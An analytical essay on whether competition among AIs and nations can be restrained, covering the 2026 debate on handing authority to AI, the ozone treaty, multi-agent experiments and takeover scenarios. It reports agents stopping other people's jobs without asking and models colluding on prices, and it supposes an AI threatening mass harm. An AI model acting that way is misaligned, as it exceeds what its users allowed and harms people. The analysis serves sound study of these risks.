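In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should. They argue that if AI becomes demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to use it would lead to deaths. They compare it to self-driving cars, which they say people should prefer to human drivers once statistics show that the cars are safer.

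Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman also argued for human agency. Mills cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI. But Amodei had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions than AI.

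Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Mills reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026) that Amodei opposes letting AI govern society, but distinguished this from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Castro notes that Amodei pointed to his past support for democratic oversight, while The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) says he did not address his earlier remarks on the subject. Axios stood by its report.

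People keep control of a task they hand over if they understand what they have delegated and can take it back. A city that licenses self-driving taxis can withdraw the licences next year. If it waits until hardly anyone knows how to drive, withdrawing the licences could bring the city to a halt, even if the taxis are as safe and follow instructions as reliably as ever. A freely chosen arrangement can therefore turn into passive loss of control without anyone deciding anything further.

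Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is useful, but some tasks also involve governing. An AI that handles every claim for disability benefit also decides how the state treats its poorest citizens. Writing software is another of his examples, and The Straits Times reports that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's codebase in September. When that software helps to build the next model, the task affects how well people can control AI in future. Amodei warned that if AI built new generations of models with too much autonomy, their abilities could grow too fast for people to control or adapt to.

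It also matters whether people had a real alternative. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks much of the industry silently agrees that AI will take over running society. But he told a Harvard audience that people agree because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity. He says he would prefer a different outcome, but the only alternative he sees is the one he fears most, that everyone dies.

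When a fish farmer switches off his filter because his neighbours have switched off theirs, neither a considered choice nor a machine's rebellion describes his position well. The same is true of a government that automates its army because its adversaries have done so. Amodei has said democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. A government that built them for this reason would be making a decision, but it would have much the same limited freedom as the farmer.

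## Can agreements and rules restrain the competition?

A treaty could restrain governments that automate their armies only because their adversaries have done so, and those governments would probably welcome it. It couldn't restrain a government that valued a huge army for its own sake, because that government would refuse to sign. In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that writers on competition, including Alexander, don't distinguish clearly enough between these two problems.

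### Races that everyone would like to stop

Two evenly matched countries that both double their spending on weapons are still evenly matched. Both would gain by returning to their earlier spending, just as the fish farmers would all gain by switching their filters on again. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such cases because nobody wants the waste, although he admits that coordinating is harder than it sounds.

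*Burning the Cosmic Commons* describes an extreme case, a race to settle space in which nobody enforces ownership. Settlers at the front turn whatever they find into more ships and move on. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. The settlers take anything that supports rapid growth but leave much of the starlight and gas, which would take too long to collect. Those who fall behind try to catch up instead of building anything that lasts. If all the settlers would rather have used the stars for something else, the race leaves them all worse off.

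An agreement to restrain competition among space colonists would have to come early. Hanson (2008) argues that how our descendants treat the space frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Once thousands of ships have left at close to the speed of light, anyone trying to enforce a new treaty could hardly catch up with them.

*Space races* gives a reason to expect less pressure than Hanson expects. His settlers make short hops, so selection has many generations to act on. If ships flew directly to distant galaxies, there would be only a few generations. In five cycles, the single-minded settlers, who took about 500 cycles to draw level with the music-loving ones, would grow from 1 per cent of the total to only about 1.05 per cent.

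### Why the ozone treaty worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known agreement to have stopped a harmful competition between countries. It covers CFCs and similar ozone-destroying chemicals, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. The firms that sold them kept the profits, while the damage spread across the world. At first, rich countries promised only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments required them to stop almost completely by 1996, and developing countries by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and the world has phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals the treaty bans. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

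Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed not to trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so staying out became more costly as more countries joined. Suppose staying out saves a country $100 million a year, and each member's refusal to trade costs it $2 million a year. The country gains $60 million a year by staying out when the treaty has 20 members, but loses $100 million a year when it has 100. Rich countries also set up a fund, which has paid out more than $3 billion to help poorer ones switch to other chemicals.

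Scientists could detect cheating because CFCs stay in the air for decades. In 2018, they reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers used measurements in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

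The treaty also had some advantages that other agreements may lack. A few large companies made most of the chemicals and could sell substitutes. American officials calculated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States even if no other country did the same, so the biggest user had little reason to wait for others. Countries would have to give up much more under an agreement to slow an AI race. Inspectors could look for large data centres, but they could not detect a secret training run from air samples, as they can with CFC emissions.

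### Do AI agents cooperate better?

Carlsmith mentions the hope that better technology will make coordination easier. Experiments with AI agents show that sharing information is not enough.

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents running on GPT-5.4-mini chose between two identical roads every day. A trip took 20 minutes on an empty road and 100 minutes if everyone used the same one, so the best result was an even split, which gave everyone a 60-minute trip. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. When the researchers added a warning that many drivers were likely to see the message and switch to that road, about 96 per cent of the agents took the road that had been more crowded, and the average trip rose to 95 minutes.

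With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its own trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching, so this was not a multipolar trap. They hardly ever switched, even after 100 rounds. The problem was that the agents ran on the same model and reacted to the warning in the same way, not that they were too selfish to cooperate. Warning only 12 of the 50 produced some of the shortest trips, because those 12 avoided the road that most of the others preferred.

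Groups of people who saw the same warning split almost evenly between the two roads. When 15 agents shared the roads with five people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44, because the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. Claude Haiku and Gemini agents also moved away from the recommended road, but they didn't get stuck on the other one. Neither did the GPT agents once they had time to reason. The most extreme result may therefore come from a weakness in one small model.

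In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), the same team found a similar problem when agents learned that capacity had increased. Sixteen agents sent jobs to two servers, one of which had failed and then recovered. In one test, nine jobs remained, and the recovered server could finish six of them and the other server two. After Claude Haiku 5.5 agents saw proof that the first server was working again, all nine chose it in every run, so six jobs succeeded and the second server sat idle. Each agent had a two in three chance of success, but any agent that switched alone to the other server would have been certain to succeed.

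All five models in the study left some capacity unused. Giving each agent in a group a different number, without instructions for using it, helped agents running on two of the models spread out and finish more jobs.

Fishers in Alanya, on the Turkish coast, found a better method in the 1970s. Unlike the agents, they had a rule about who should go where. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described how about a hundred of them agreed on a list of fishing spots and drew lots for them each September. Every day, each boat moved one spot east, and from January they moved back west, so everyone had a turn at the best places. Enforcing the rule took almost no effort, because anyone who took another boat's spot would meet its crew there.

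### When agents work for different people

Drivers on two identical roads have no real conflict of interest. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested a harder case, in which agents worked for different people who each wanted a share of the same thing. In one of its four settings, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent run their computing jobs overnight, but their shared budget was too small for all the jobs. Paliskara et al. compared the value of the completed work with the best possible result.

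| Model | Separate agents that could not communicate | Separate agents that could communicate | One agent serving everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 7% | 30% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 12% | 32% |

Communication helped a great deal here, but not enough. Many agents in larger groups never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did fell from 66 per cent in groups of four to 10 per cent in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without asking, an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times a night. Groups usually completed more valuable work on nights when this happened, though the people whose jobs were stopped might have objected.

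Paliskara and colleagues then added a leader with no jobs of its own. Every version they tried improved the result, even one in which the leader could only give advice. Groups of four and eight did better than the single agent serving everyone when their leader ranked jobs by value. In another setting, where agents had to find urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, a few clear instructions were enough to raise the share of cases that Opus 5 agents handled successfully from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. A single agent without the instructions handled 84.3 per cent successfully.

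These results are encouraging because the remedies were easy to apply, and agents followed a leader even when their own users' jobs might lose out. But a company that pays for an agent may not want it to do that. If the company trained its agent to ignore the leader's advice while rivals' agents kept following it, the company would get a larger share of the budget. The experiments did not include this incentive.

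### Naming someone responsible

Agents can also neglect safety when they all share the same goal. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It couldn't do both, since treating even 27 of every 100 patients would bring the average cost to $1,445, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

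A team of one manager and eight programmers sacrificed more sepsis detection than a single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With two weaker models, it was only 1 and 5 points lower. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between team and single agent of the five models, at 3 points. So a model's behaviour on its own is a poor guide to how a team of copies will behave.

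Most of the gap on the sepsis task came from what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Team members were less likely to test the finished program, and less likely to fix a dangerous fault they found outside their own part of the work. Neither telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety nor having them review one another's code reliably helped. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked well for three of the five models. The most reliable remedy was to name a safety lead and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

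A company could easily give its own agents a leader. Rival companies or countries would first have to agree on who should lead and what powers the leader should have, and reaching agreement was their original problem. Agents that cooperate well may also cooperate against outsiders, as language models did when they kept prices high in simulated markets.

### Can good values copy a winning strategy?

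Even perfect cooperation would not solve Carlsmith's second problem, in which good values are at a disadvantage in themselves. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, examined a claim that would rule this out. The claim is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use an equivalent one to gain about as much flexible influence, which they could decide later how to use. If this is true, and people and the AI systems that serve them started with 99 per cent of the world's resources, they could expect to end up with about 99 per cent.

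The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could put a cross anywhere and then follow that strategy as if they were the second player, because an extra cross is never a disadvantage. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists.

Carlsmith imagines a contest between someone who wants to create as much happiness as possible and an AI that wants paperclips. Both need factories, energy and protection from attack. They can do the same things until the end, when one makes happy minds and the other paperclips.

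But people can't copy a strategy they don't understand. Wei Dai, a commenter on Christiano's essay, objected that an AI that goes along with its users' mistakes will lose to one that pursues its own goals without interference. Christiano replied that users needn't choose the strategy themselves. They could ask the AI to gain influence for them and make sure they stayed in control of it. That seems right if the AI is reliably aligned with its users, but then most of the work is in aligning it. Christiano also worried that people might give their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

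People with good values won't use some strategies, even if they understand them. A ruthless AI could lie, or threaten to kill millions of people unless it got its way. People who care about the victims won't make the same threat, and they are more likely to give in to it. The most efficient workers might be minds that suffer, and someone who refused to create them would have to use less efficient ones.

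Good values may also include protecting people who contribute nothing to the competition. How much this matters depends on whether the resources it requires grow over time. Suppose two sides start with 100 units of resources each and grow by 10 per cent per cycle. One side puts everything into growth. The other also looks after people, using either 5 units or 5 per cent of its resources each cycle.

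| Cycles | Caring side's share if it spends 5 units | Caring side's share if it spends 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 41% | 37% |
| 50 | 34% | 7% |
| 100 | 33% | 0.6% |

If caring takes a fixed 5 units, the caring side's share never falls below a third, and most of the decline comes early, when 5 units is a large part of what it has. If the amount grows in proportion to what the caring side has, that side eventually has almost nothing left. Feeding and housing a stable population is closer to the first case. Refusing to use the most efficient workers is closer to the second, because it affects everything the caring side produces.

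### Rivals who don't want an agreement

The hardest case in Carlsmith's talk is a rival with power-maximising values, which treat growth and resources as ends in themselves. He calls such values "locust-like", though he later regretted the term because it suggests a pest.

An AI that wants paperclips would readily agree with other settlers that none of them should burn whole galaxies to travel slightly faster, because it would like to keep most of each new galaxy for making paperclips. A power-maximiser would burn the galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner, and an agreement to stop would deprive it of what it wants. It would also enjoy an arms race. It is therefore a mistake to hold back in the hope that it will do the same.

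Carlsmith concedes that he picked these values because they defeat the assumption, and that real competition might never produce such a rival. But he thinks competition pushes in that direction. A firm that begins to value growth for its own sake has an advantage over one that wants to grow only so that its owners can retire, and the change can happen gradually.

Settlers who want to create happy lives might cancel that advantage by being patient. They could travel as fast as the power-maximisers and put off creating those lives until there was nothing left to claim. Their ships would already carry an AI and enormous amounts of data, so instructions to create happy lives later would add almost no weight. If the instructions slowed the ships by one part in a trillion, the ships would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after travelling 10 billion light-years. The expansion of the universe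 puts more distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race has to end. Computers can also check copies of the instructions against one another, so the plan would be unlikely to change on the way.

This is a convincing answer to the worry that good intentions would slow settlers down, but it is less convincing about waste. Patient settlers would have to burn as many resources as their rivals for as long as doing so made them faster. They would save only the resources they reached near the end, when little was left to compete for.

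They would also have to keep what they had claimed. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that defence will be easier than attack in space at about 80 per cent, because distances are so great that whoever arrives first could use a small part of a star's resources for defence, while an attacker would need to send far more. On this view, doing nothing about power-maximisers would lose about a fifth of the future's value on average. The commenter accepts that the largest and most efficient structures might be easy targets. Carlsmith is surprised that people are so confident about wars nobody has fought, and his doubts seem reasonable.

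### Stopping some competitors from arising

If nobody can persuade or outrun such rivals, the remaining option is to stop them from arising or growing strong. Penalties that remove misaligned AI variants are a mild version of this. Carlsmith also considers bans on creating agents with power-maximising values, and limits on settling space, reproduction, military power and technology itself. He finds this approach frightening and compares it to the myth of Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him, but was overthrown by a child who escaped.

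In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander hoped for a superintelligent AI that would control the entire universe and optimise for what people value. He called it a "Gardener" and argued that this was the only way to stop competition from eroding human values. Because it would control everything, the Gardener could protect art, love and everything else that doesn't help anyone compete.

Hanson replied that he saw enormous risks in making one AI grow fast enough to conquer everything and then hoping its designers had got its values right. He also fears that any single worldwide system would decay or destroy itself, and that its rulers would stop people from settling places the rulers could not control. He thinks competition between the largest groups has so far been the only reliable cure for such decay. Animals with brains have competed for at least half a billion years, and he thinks their lives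 have been worth living on average.

He accepts that competition will change what people value. His descendants might communicate by text instead of speech and lose interest in music, for example, and he doesn't find that terrible. But every winner so far has been a living creature with a body to look after, so the past may be a poor guide to competition between programs.

Hanson would consider the gamble if he were sure that every alternative was nearly worthless. If a future under a good Gardener is worth 100, one under a bad Gardener is worth nothing, and competition would preserve a value of 20, the gamble is worth taking when the chance of a good Gardener is above 20 per cent. If a bad Gardener would instead be a tyrant whose rule was as bad as the good future was good, with a value of −100, the chance has to be above 60 per cent. If competition would also preserve 60, it has to be above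 80 per cent. People who disagree about whether to take the gamble may therefore agree about AI and disagree mainly about how bad competition and tyranny would be.

A single ruler might not end competition either. Human dictators have to keep their generals and ministers loyal, and a rival who spends less on the public can offer these supporters more. An AI that didn't need such supporters might avoid this problem, but it would still need to prevent its own parts and copies from competing with one another.

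### The case for keeping power dispersed

When power is dispersed, one ruler's mistake needn't be everyone's. In the 1430s, the Chinese court ended its ocean voyages, and nobody else in China could send a comparable fleet. When the king of Portugal turned Columbus down, Columbus could try Spain. Dispersed power does not guarantee good results, and the voyages that followed were a catastrophe for the people of the Americas. But dispersing power makes it harder for one authority to stop everyone from exploring, learning or changing their minds, whereas an authority strong enough to prevent every dangerous competitor could also prevent anyone from correcting its mistakes.

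Error may be a greater danger than malice. Someone who tried to make humanity's values permanent in 1700 would probably have included the acceptance of slavery. A well-meaning ruler could preserve a similar mistake today without anyone recognising it. Carlsmith worries about a world that is safe from harmful competition because nothing in it ever changes.

He also thinks people may have been too pessimistic about a fully competitive world. Power-maximisers would need to build spaceships, solve new problems and keep becoming more intelligent. If any mind that can model itself and its surroundings is conscious, such a world would be full of conscious beings. They might cooperate, because cooperation is useful, and their strategies might be as varied as the species in a rainforest.

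Other good things look less secure. Cooperation gives the strong a reason to be kind to useful partners but not to the weak, and nobody knows whether pleasure helps a mind compete. Carlsmith suggests that a person's opinion of wild nature, with its beauty and suffering, may be a fair guide to what they would think of this world. He thinks this world could plausibly be very bad, and that people therefore shouldn't simply let it happen. He tentatively concludes that the best futures need a good deal of restraint on competition, at least where power-maximising values are concerned.

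### Rules about conduct

If only power-maximising values needed restraining, competition could be restrained with far less control than the Gardener Alexander proposed. Most countries already forbid private armies and slavery while letting people compete in many other ways. A similar rule for advanced AI could leave people free to live by any values except a few dangerous ones.

Somebody would still have to recognise those values. A firm that reinvests all its profits for ten years may be saving for its owners' retirement or growing for the sake of growth, and its accounts would look the same either way. The same problem arises with settlers who postpone their happy lives until the race is over. The better they copy the power-maximisers, the harder it is for an inspector to tell the two groups apart.

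Rules about conduct avoid this difficulty. A law against burning stars for speed, or against making unlicensed copies, applies to all settlers, whatever their goals. Most settlers would welcome such a law for the same reason evenly matched countries welcome a limit on weapons. Power-maximisers would not, so the others would need enough strength to enforce it. They are most likely to have that strength before the race begins, just as people can best obtain binding commitments from AI while they still have leverage over it.
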